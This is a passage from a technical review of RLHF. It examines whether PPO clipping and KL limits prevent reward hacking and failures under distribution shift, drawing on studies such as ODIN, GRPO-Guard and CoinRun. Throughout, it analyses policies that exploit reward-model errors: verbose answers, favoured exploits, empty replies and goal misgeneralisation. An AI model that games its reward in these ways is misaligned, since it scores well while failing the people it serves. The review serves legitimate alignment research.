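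Later theoretical work has refined the conditions but not removed them. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again recovers the true reward up to a constant only when that reward depends on the state alone. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how well learned rewards work with different policy-training algorithms, then restates the condition on the dynamics in algebraic terms and proposes a hybrid method for transfer.

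These results do not carry over to chat models. The state of a chat model is the text so far, and each partial text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Two texts are therefore linked only if they are identical except for the last token, so the decomposability condition fails. Restricting the reward to states also excludes very little, because the text so far already contains every action the model has taken. The dynamics of text never change, since a new token always goes at the end. A chat model trained on cooking questions and evaluated on tax law instead gets new prompts, and AIRL's theorem does not cover states the reward model has never learned to score.

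### Retrained and frozen rewards

In each round, GAIL collects new behaviour from the policy, takes one gradient step on the classifier, and then takes one TRPO step on the policy. This is the most favourable setting for a limit on step size, because the classifier has been trained on the current policy's behaviour and its scores are most reliable for similar behaviour. A small step keeps the new policy's behaviour similar until the next round collects new data.

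Ho and Ermon say they use TRPO to stop noise in the gradient from changing the policy too much. The idea that small steps also keep the classifier up to date is an inference from how the algorithm works. They did not test a version without TRPO's limit on policy changes, so the size of either benefit is unknown.

An exact calculation can separate the effect of small steps from the effect of retraining. It uses SPIN, a method for language models that Zeng and colleagues describe. SPIN trains a function to tell demonstrations from the current policy's answers, then maximises that function with a KL penalty for leaving the current policy. With a perfect classifier and a step size $s$, the update is

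$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{s}.$$

If the classifier is retrained before every step, each step multiplies the log-ratio between the demonstrators and the policy by $1-s$, apart from a constant. After $K$ steps a fraction $(1-s)^K$ of the original gap remains, so for small $s$ the policy converges to the demonstrators' distribution. If the classifier is frozen after its first training, every step repeats the same update. The remaining fraction is then $1 - Ks$, which reaches zero and then becomes negative as the policy overshoots the demonstrators' distribution. The next table shows the share of essays among the egg answers for $s = 0.1$, calculated from the frequencies given earlier.

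| Steps | Classifier retrained every step | Classifier frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 13% | 20% |
| 20 | 17% | 48% |
| 50 | 20% | 96% |

Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would have no effect in either column, because every ratio between successive policies stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Under the frozen reward, the policy reaches the demonstrators' 20 per cent at step 10 and then exaggerates whatever set them apart from the original model. Sun and van der Schaar rely on this kind of extrapolation to do better than the fine-tuned model. It helps if the demonstrators differ from the original model mainly in quality, but if they differ mainly in style, the policy learns an exaggerated version of that style.

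In the retrained case, the policy converges only if the step size $s$ is below 2. With $s = 3$, the share of essays jumps from 5 to 75 per cent after one step and falls to 0.02 per cent after the next, and the swings keep growing. A strict limit on the ratios would prevent these swings, so that retraining could still correct the policy. A real classifier also makes errors, more often on inputs unlike its training data, which strengthens the case for small steps.

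At best, retraining reproduces the demonstrators' answers, including the one in five with unwanted history. Fu and colleagues found that a classifier that scored whole sequences of robot behaviour overfitted easily and gave a poor training signal. Language-model versions usually score whole answers too, but they use far larger networks and more data.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward predictor for Atari games on human comparisons of short clips, and normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. In one variant, they used only comparisons gathered at the start. The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and maximising it led to strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded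 that human feedback has to continue during training.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to this approach. To test a finished reward model, the researchers froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In some games the predicted reward went up while the actual game score collapsed. The reward model had worked while it was learning alongside the original agent, but the new agent found errors that nobody was correcting any more.

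Neither Atari result tests a step limit, because neither agent used a trust region. The next table compares the training set-ups.

| Study | Reward while the policy trains | How the policy is trained | Trust region around the old policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon (GAIL) | Retrained every round | TRPO | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues (AIRL), robots, learning the reward | Retrained every round | TRPO | Yes |
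| Fu and colleagues (AIRL), robots, transfer test | Frozen | TRPO | Yes |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Retrained every round | Towards the KL-penalised optimum | No, the penalty is to a fixed reference |
| Sun and van der Schaar | Frozen | Not trained, best of several answers | No |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari, early comparisons only | No new human data | Advantage actor-critic | No |
| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen test | Frozen | Deep Q-learning | No |

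The AIRL transfer test comes closest to the situation in the question. It combined a frozen reward learned from demonstrations, a changed environment and a limit on each policy update, although the limit was TRPO's rather than PPO's and the demonstrators were trained policies rather than people. Agents trained on rewards for states and actions still headed for the blocked passage in the maze, while agents trained on a state-only reward reached the goal. All of them were trained with the same trust region, so the difference came from the form of the reward, and the trust region did not make up for a wrongly learned reward.

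## Distribution shift during training and at evaluation

In AIRL's transfer test, the researchers deliberately changed the maze. When a chat model is trained, the distribution also shifts without anyone planning it, because the policy changes and its answers become less and less like those the reward model learned from. Clipping restrains changes in the policy, so it could plausibly help with this shift. It can help much less with shift at evaluation, which comes from outside the training loop.

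### How a small average error grows

In the three-response example, the reward model's only error is overrating the exploit by 8 points. The starting policy gives the exploit in one of every thousand answers, so the average gap between proxy and true reward is 0.008. A developer who tested the reward model on the starting policy's answers would find it right 99.9 per cent of the time. After 60 steps, the exploit makes up 55 per cent of the answers and the average gap is about 4.4.

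Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on this growth. (The clipping in their title caps the log-ratio inside the KL penalty and is a separate operation from PPO's.) If $e$ is the reward model's error on a prompt and answer, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[e]\big| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

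The left side is the average error on the policy's current answers. The square root measures the typical error on the reward model's training data. The coverage coefficient $C$ is 1 when the two distributions match and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were rare in those data. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but the inequality holds on any scale. If the reward model was trained on the starting policy's answers, its typical error in the example is 0.25, and the run looks like this.

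| Steps | Share of exploit | Average gap | Coverage coefficient | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.008 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 12.2% | 0.97 | 4.0 | 1.02 |
| 60 | 54.7% | 4.38 | 17.3 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 98.6% | 7.89 | 31.2 | 7.89 |

The bound is loose at first and almost exact by step 60, because the policy has moved towards the one response the reward model scores incorrectly. Training on the reward model's scores tends to produce this worst case, since it raises the probability of responses that the model scores too highly.

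An upper bound can't prove that harm will occur, and a policy can move a long way without reaching any responses where the reward model is wrong. But *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues) shows that a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret under distribution shift, as summarized in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). Regret is the difference between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the policy earns. In the three-response example, which has this property, the best response is worth 1 and the policy earns −2.33 after 60 steps, so its regret is 3.33.

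The failure in the example requires only that the overrated response be rare in the training data, so that it adds little to the average error, and that the policy be free to make it common. A lower training error doesn't prevent the failure if the error is lower only because the exploit is rarer. If the exploit starts as one in a million responses, the average gap starts at 0.000008 and still reaches about 4.2 by step 127.

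Limiting each update slows the growth of $C$. For a policy that starts from the reward model's training distribution, $C^2$ is the average factor by which the current policy's answers have become more probable. If no update could multiply a response's probability by more than 1.2, $C$ could be at most $1.2^{N/2}$ after $N$ updates, which is 1.1 after one update, 2.5 after ten and 237 after 60. Even a strict limit would therefore keep a reward model usable for only a few updates after its training, and PPO's clipping doesn't enforce a strict limit.

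### Re-weighting the reward model towards the current policy

Even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers would not solve the problem unless the network can represent human preferences exactly. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model only approximates those preferences, and that training finds the approximation that fits best on the starting policy's answers. A later policy writes different answers, for which a different approximation would fit best.

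Their method reuses the old comparisons with new weights. A comparison between answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{current}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)}.$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the long answer about eggs and half as likely to write the short one, a comparison between them gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In theory, the reward model would need retraining after every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 answers. Each time, they also replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy and reset the critic.

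They tested the method mainly on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the gold scorer. Over three runs with a model of 1 billion parameters, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9 per cent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 per cent. A single further run separated the parts of the method:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, KL reference moved to the current policy | 67.5% |
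| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Reference resets can be dangerous, but a run can gain true reward from the extra freedom if the penalty has stopped it well before the peak. Weakening the original penalty also improved PPO, though by less than the full method did.

Ackermann and colleagues re-weighted the data only very mildly in the language experiments. Importance weights vary enormously, so they raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair of answers that had become a million times more probable would then count only about 1.4 per cent more. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0 and 74.4 per cent, with no clear trend. These results show that the whole procedure works better than PPO, but they are weak evidence for the theoretical correction. A small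 test with two-dimensional actions used the full weights and supports the theory more directly. In that test, the reward model's accuracy fell as the PPO policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. With re-weighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

Re-weighting also works only if the data include the comparisons that need more weight. In the three-response example, a comparison between the exploit and the good response should get a weight of about 740 after 60 steps. A set of 1,000 comparisons from the starting policy would contain 0.6 such pairs on average, and would often contain none.

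Ackermann and colleagues note that their method requires the probability with which the original policy produced each training answer. This probability is unknown when the answer is a demonstration written by a person. A developer could estimate it with a model fitted to the demonstrations, but that model's errors would then affect the importance weights.

### A reward that stayed accurate

Policy-induced shift doesn't always make a reward unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge whose score is meant to equal the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key hidden from the judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. Answers grew longer without earning more reward.

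The judge was not calibrated on this policy's answers, so the result is a success under distribution shift. However, it covers only questions with a definite answer, and training put limited optimization pressure on the judge. In 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so those groups gave the policy almost no usable signal. A hundred steps may also be too few for reward hacking to appear, since the policies of Cheng and colleagues began giving empty replies only at step 270.

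### What clipping can detect about new prompts

PPO applies clipping only during training, and its effect on each token depends only on the token's probability ratio and the sign of its advantage. Suppose a token in a cooking answer and a token in a tax-law answer both have a ratio of 1.1 and an advantage of +0.6. Clipping treats them identically, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of comparisons about cooking and none about tax.

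Tang and colleagues make the separation explicit by splitting the coverage coefficient into two factors:

$$C \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}}.$$

$C_{\text{policy}}$ depends on how far the policy has moved from the one that supplied the reward model's training answers, measured at the prompt where it has moved furthest. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ depends only on how the prompts have changed. If 1 per cent of the reward model's training prompts concerned tax law and all the evaluation prompts do, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 10, and freezing the policy would not reduce it. If the training data contained no tax prompts, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

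A reward model's accuracy on new prompts matters directly when it is used to score answers to them. This can happen when developers run reinforcement learning on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, or when a finished product uses the reward model to choose among several answers. Otherwise, the reward model affects answers to new prompts only through what the policy learned from earlier scores.

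### How accurate reward models are on shifted data

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of shifted prompts and shifted responses separately. They took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated its test data into French, Spanish and German. The table gives the model's accuracy at picking the preferred summary, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

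| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Shifted responses did more damage than shifted prompts and left the reward model overconfident. When LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted random words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and the drop in confidence caught up only when the text was far from normal. A policy that drifts gradually would therefore first produce text on which the reward model is overconfident. But LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift, and machine translation may make good and bad summaries harder to tell apart.

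They also tried to detect shifted inputs from the size of the reward model's scores. Given one ordinary and one shifted example, the detector ranked them correctly 73 per cent of the time for translated responses and 63 per cent for translated prompts. Both rates are better than chance, but the detector is not accurate enough to decide reliably which scores to trust.

The reward model in that study is old and small. Newer ones do much better on standard tests, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models scored at least 20 points lower on its test than on the original RewardBench. The new test has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. Part of the drop comes from the format, because models must pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. A model that judges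 90 per cent of pairs correctly would pick the best of four 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. The results by topic are therefore more informative than the overall drop. The top model scored 98.4 per cent at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3 per cent at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee a good result from reinforcement learning. Performance could fall significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

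Reward models can fail when only the wording of their input changes. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, edited test examples in ways that preserved their meaning or the ranking of the answers. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate on the edited examples, and sometimes did much worse than random guessing. Accuracy below 50 per cent is worse for training than noise, because the average update can then favour the worse answer. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult part of RewardBench.

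*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adjust their preferences to the prompt. Each item has four responses in different styles and a separate prompt to match each style. For example, one prompt calls for a terse legal definition of armed robbery, and another for a casual explanation for teenagers. A reward model that always preferred the same style would get about half the pairs right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0 per cent, compared with 78.4 per cent on *RewardBench 2*, where guessing would score half as much. Much of its apparent skill therefore doesn't carry over to unusual requests.

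The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward scores vary much more on unfamiliar subjects than on familiar ones. With greater variation, more outputs get undeservedly high scores, and a policy can learn to produce those outputs.

The largest drop comes from robotics, where *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a reward model on tasks such as opening a drawer and tested it on variations such as closing one. Its accuracy on pairs fell from 93 to 51 per cent. Most of the fall came from random movements, which deserved almost no reward but received some. On expert movements, the model's rank correlation with the true reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This is unfortunate for reinforcement learning because an untrained policy starts with nearly random movements.

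*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that general vision-language models often gave different judgements of the same robot behaviour when the task description was rephrased. Models trained specifically to give rewards were considerably more consistent. A model could be accurate on average and still give inconsistent judgements across paraphrases, so accuracy and consistency need to be tested separately.

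All these figures measure accuracy on fixed sets of answers. The problem is probably worse in reinforcement learning, which keeps searching for answers that score well.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail on new data even when its reward contains no errors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

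Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 different levels, using a clipping range of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 24 gradient steps per batch, so clipping had ample opportunity to take effect. But it could not have separated the two goals, because on the training levels an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right take much the same actions and earn the same reward. They did not vary the clipping range, but no value of $\varepsilon$ would have added the information needed to distinguish the goals.

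Some agents reach the coin only because it happens to lie on their path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The critic learned a different wrong goal from the policy's. Its predictions were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the critic's predictions fell once the agent was past it, but the agent kept running right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. So the policy had evidently not just copied the critic's mistake.

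Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from failures caused by a badly specified reward. A policy that hacks its reward earns a high score for unwanted behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent earned a low score in the test because the reward correctly gave it nothing for reaching the wall. Scoring the test behaviour with the training reward can therefore distinguish the two problems. This check is less reliable when the reward is learned, because the reward model may mistakenly give a high score on an unfamiliar prompt.

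Learning the reward from demonstrations also makes it harder to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, because many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. If a reward model learned from recordings of people collecting coins at the right-hand end of a level, it might reward moving right. An agent trained on it would run past a coin placed elsewhere and still receive full reward. The agent would behave as it did in CoinRun, but the error would now be in the reward, so the behaviour would count as reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation with this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

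More varied training data helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

### Whether small drift protects behaviour on new prompts

Limiting how much reinforcement learning changes a model could plausibly still help on new prompts. A chat model has learned from a huge range of text before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning on cooking questions changes it only slightly, its answers on tax law should stay close to its earlier ones, which the reward model's errors could not have distorted. The CoinRun results don't refute this, because those agents started untrained and had no earlier behaviour to preserve.

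The argument concerns total drift, which clipping at its usual settings does little to limit. It also depends on which prompts developers use to measure the drift. A small KL divergence on cooking prompts doesn't limit the change on tax prompts. The model uses the same weights for both, and a change to those weights that barely affects its responses to one kind of prompt may affect its responses to another much more.

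*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. The study used models that contain more than one policy and select one at the start of each answer. In one experiment, the policies were named Alice and Bob, and each had its own set of prompts with the same underlying questions. Reinforcement learning on Bob's prompts raised accuracy on those prompts but reduced it to zero on Alice's. The study attributes this collapse to the model selecting Bob every time, not to a loss of ability. Training on Alice's prompts had the reverse effect.

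This kind of failure needs little drift from the starting policy. Suppose a model initially chooses Alice or Bob with equal probability on the training prompts, and training changes only that choice. When the model always chooses Bob, its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Ackermann and colleagues plot divergences in the tens for their summarisation runs. Even if clipping strictly prevented each update from multiplying a choice's probability by more than 1.2, four updates would be enough to raise Bob's probability from one half to nearly 1.

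The models in this study were unusually easy to switch from one behaviour to another, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary chat models fail in this way. It does show that a small measured drift on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its good behaviour on other prompts. If the starting policy already behaves badly on the new prompts, staying close to it would preserve the bad behaviour.

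## Experiments that varied clipping and measured reward hacking

The most direct test of whether clipping prevents reward hacking is to change the clipping rule and evaluate the results with something other than the training reward. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 come close to doing this. None of them trained its reward on demonstrations, and the two from 2024 used language models that are now several generations old.

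### Narrower clipping and longer answers

*ODIN* (2024) trained the same chat model, Vicuna-7B, with clipping ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The reward model was trained on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of ranked conversations, and was strongly biased towards length. It scored the preferred answer higher in 86.8 per cent of test pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but in only 39.3 per cent where they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing more.

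GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's on 300 prompts from a separate dataset. The result is a win score:

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}}.$$

GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so a higher win score could be a sign of hacking. *ODIN* therefore plots the score against average length and compares the best scores that different settings reached at each length.

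Without reward clipping, smaller values of $\varepsilon$ raised this frontier by about 2.5 points. *ODIN* attributes this to clipping stopping the policy from becoming overconfident about answers with a positive advantage. This reduces hacking if the reward model overrates some of those answers.

The improvement is small. On 300 prompts, 2.5 points is seven or eight net wins, and changing four losses to wins would be enough to produce it. The frontier also consists of the best results from many runs, most of them evaluated at three checkpoints, so one lucky run can raise it.

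The comparison of clipping ranges also included runs in which clipping could have no effect. The software collected 32, 64 or 256 answers at a time and took one gradient step on each group of 32, so a batch gave one, two or eight steps. When a batch gives only one step, the policy being updated is the one that generated the answers, so there is nothing to clip. Any difference between values of $\varepsilon$ in the runs with batches of 32 was therefore due to chance.

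Larger batches made long answers more likely. They might have been expected to reduce hacking, because more of the answers come from an older policy that has had less time to learn the exploit. Near the starting model's average length of 220 tokens, runs with larger batches also scored lower than runs on fully fresh data, so the best results at that length came from runs in which clipping did nothing. A narrow clipping range may have helped mainly by undoing part of the harm from larger batches, although *ODIN* does not report the effect of $\varepsilon$ separately for each batch size.

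The software also replaced the old policy less often when batches were larger. Over the 702 gradient steps in each run, it did so 702 times with the smallest batch and about 88 times with the largest. If limiting the change per batch were enough to limit the change over the whole run, the largest batch should have had the advantage.

When the researchers added reward clipping, which capped the reward model's score at 2 or 4 in either direction, results improved overall, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ no longer clearly helped. Clipping ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. If narrower clipping reliably reduced hacking, 0.4 should have done worst. Reward clipping may already have removed most of the extra reward for long answers, leaving little for ratio clipping to prevent. The original 2.5-point difference may also have been partly noise.

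*ODIN* proposes changing the reward model rather than the policy update. The reward model has two outputs, and their sum is trained to fit human comparisons. Training also makes one output correlate with answer length and removes that correlation from the other. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output. This cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent.

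Policies trained on the new reward beat the ordinary ones at every average length of 210 tokens or more. The ordinary runs had the larger search budget, which covered the three clipping ranges, reward clipping and a length penalty. For this one kind of hacking, fixing the reward worked better than any clipping range in the search.

### Removing clipping altogether

Ahmadian and colleagues, also in 2024, trained a Llama-7B model on Anthropic-HH with both policy clipping and value-loss clipping turned off, so their result covers the two together. The training reward rose about as much as with clipping. When they also removed the probability ratio, which turns PPO into a basic policy gradient, the results were if anything slightly better.

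This is expected if clipping affects less than 5 per cent of the loss. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch, and clipping can act only on the second. If the 5 per cent figure averages both steps equally, clipping affected less than 10 per cent of the loss on the second step.

They attribute this to the model's state before RLHF. One update can drastically change the behaviour of an untrained robot controller, but a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In their Llama model, after the first token of an answer, the most probable token had about 60 per cent of the probability at each point and the top 16 together had more than 90 per cent. They argue that large, destructive updates are therefore rare in RLHF.

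The results of the clipping test are plotted as the reward used in training. That reward would look just as good if the policy were exploiting the reward model, so the test does not measure reward hacking. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study over-optimisation.

Their win rates, judged by GPT-4, come a little closer. They compare PPO with the basic policy gradient, which has no clipping.

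| Task and model | PPO | Basic policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Anthropic-HH, Pythia-6.9B | 29.2% | 36.4% |
| Anthropic-HH, Llama-7B | 32.0% | 52.3% |

The unclipped method produced better answers in all three cases, whereas it should have produced worse ones if clipping had been preventing a lot of hacking. However, the two methods also differ in how they estimate advantages, and in the Llama experiment PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the basic policy gradient. A judge that favours longer answers would widen the 20-point gap between the methods, so that gap cannot be attributed to removing clipping.

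### Image models in which the upper limit never acted

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found a case where clipping was on but only half of it worked. They trained image generators, which start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. During reinforcement learning, each step also adds a little new noise, so the next version of the image is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution around the network's prediction. GRPO clips the ratio of the draw's probabilities under the current and old policies.

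With Flow-GRPO, an existing method of this kind, no ratio exceeded $1+\varepsilon$ during training, so clipping never limited updates towards higher-reward images. Ratios did fall below $1-\varepsilon$, but in large numbers only at the last denoising step.

Wang, Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the formula for the ratio. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the change in the network's prediction since the old policy, $v$ the variance of the noise added at that step, and $z$ the noise actually drawn. Then

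$$\log \rho = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2v} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot z}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

The second term is zero on average and the first is never positive, so the typical ratio lies below 1. The variance $v$ also changes from step to step, which means that a single clipping range cannot suit them all. (The average log-ratio is negative in language models too, where it equals minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one. The size of the shift relative to the clipping range is what matters, and the range here was only 0.0001.)

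The correction adds the missing term back and rescales the result so that the ratios have a similar spread at every step. Clipping then acted about equally often in both directions. A second change reweights the gradients so that no single noise level dominates training.

The next table compares the original and corrected methods after the same number of training steps. The gold score averages three separate models of image quality and equals 1 for the generator before reinforcement learning.

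| Generator | Training reward | Proxy score, original | Proxy score, corrected | Gold score, original | Gold score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Object counts, colours and positions | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M | Correct text in the image | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev | Object counts, colours and positions | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
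| Flux.1-dev | Correct text in the image | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In every row, the proxy scores are nearly equal and the corrected method has the higher gold score, so it didn't do better merely by learning less. People who compared 100 pairs of images on each of two tasks also clearly preferred the corrected method's images.

The whole difference can't be credited to clipping, though. On SD3.5-M, the corrected runs used a learning rate a third as large as the original ones, and they used the new gradient weights as well. A separate test on the text task changed the components one at a time:

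- Correcting only the average of the ratios, which mainly changes which images get clipped, substantially slowed the fall in gold score.
- Giving the ratios a similar spread at every step slowed the fall further. It also slightly slowed the rise in proxy score, because clipping now stopped more of the high-scoring images.
- A different set of gradient weights, taken from earlier work and used without any correction to clipping, made training faster and brought on hacking much sooner.

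The first two results are the best evidence in these studies that clipping can reduce over-optimisation when it works as intended. The third shows that gradient weights also matter. Wang, Liang and colleagues present this test as curves without final scores, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement from 0.88 to 0.99 came from clipping.

The evidence is also weakest for the kind of reward the question is about. PickScore was the only training reward learned from human preferences, and with it the gold score rose above its starting level under either method. The large falls in gold score came from rewards that measure only objects or text in the picture. But a rising gold score doesn't rule out hacking. With PickScore, the original method produced distorted body proportions and nearly identical faces from different random seeds, which the three quality models evidently did not penalise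 enough.

Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot eliminate hacking caused by flaws in the reward model. In the first row of the table, the corrected method still ended 11 per cent below the original generator's gold score.

### A penalty in place of clipping

Çağatan and colleagues argue from the opposite direction, that clipping contributes to hacking and that replacing it reduces the problem. Their objective for each token, taken over from *Simple Policy Optimization*, is

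$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2.$$

Its slope with respect to the ratio is $A - |A|(\rho-1)/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token's advantage is +0.6, the two rules affect the ratio as follows.

| Ratio | Slope with clipping | Slope with the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.9 |

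Despite its name, Clipping-Free Policy Optimization restrains the policy more firmly than clipping does. Its objective weakens the policy update before the probability ratio reaches 1.2 and reverses it beyond that point. A better result with this method would therefore be little evidence about the effect of removing restraint, and would be consistent with the finding in *ODIN* that a narrower clipping range helped.

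The RLHF experiment started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and used an existing reward model. Both versions used RLOO to compute advantages and kept the software's default settings, so they differed only in their objective.

| Model | AlpacaEval, raw win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.52 | 5.22 | 6.5 | 59.59 |
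| Clipping | 18.17 | 7.25 | 21.8 | 47.00 |
| Quadratic penalty | 17.08 | 11.26 | 20.1 | 55.64 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge, while IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The raw AlpacaEval win rate was slightly higher with clipping, but most of the advantage over the starting model disappeared after correcting for length. Answers also grew longer as the reward rose during training with clipping, while their length stayed stable with the penalty. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the clipped run was exploiting verbosity, and the raw and length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates support that conclusion.

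The same pattern appeared without a KL penalty to the reference policy, so that penalty was not responsible for it.

The reason for the better scores is less certain. With clipping, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas with the penalty it rose slowly and steadily. Çağatan and colleagues compared the methods using the same training recipe, but not at the same level of reward. A policy that has gained less of a flawed reward will usually have hacked it less, so a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have given the clipped run the same benefit. They did not tune either method, so the default settings may have been too aggressive for clipping. The experiment also had no run with neither clipping nor the penalty, which would be needed to tell whether clipping caused hacking or only failed to stop it.

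Çağatan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, rewarding correct answers. The penalty, which was the slower method, matched clipping on one test of competition problems. It did worse on GSM8K, which has school-level problems, for the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Those models, when trained with the penalty, more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language, apparently because they had learned less about following instructions.

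### Performance away from the training task

Three of these studies also tested models on tasks that the reward did not cover. This is a form of evaluation shift, but none of the three was designed to test whether the reward model stayed accurate on new prompts. *ODIN* reports results on these tasks only for its two kinds of reward model, not for different clipping ranges. The other two studies compare clipping with a changed rule.

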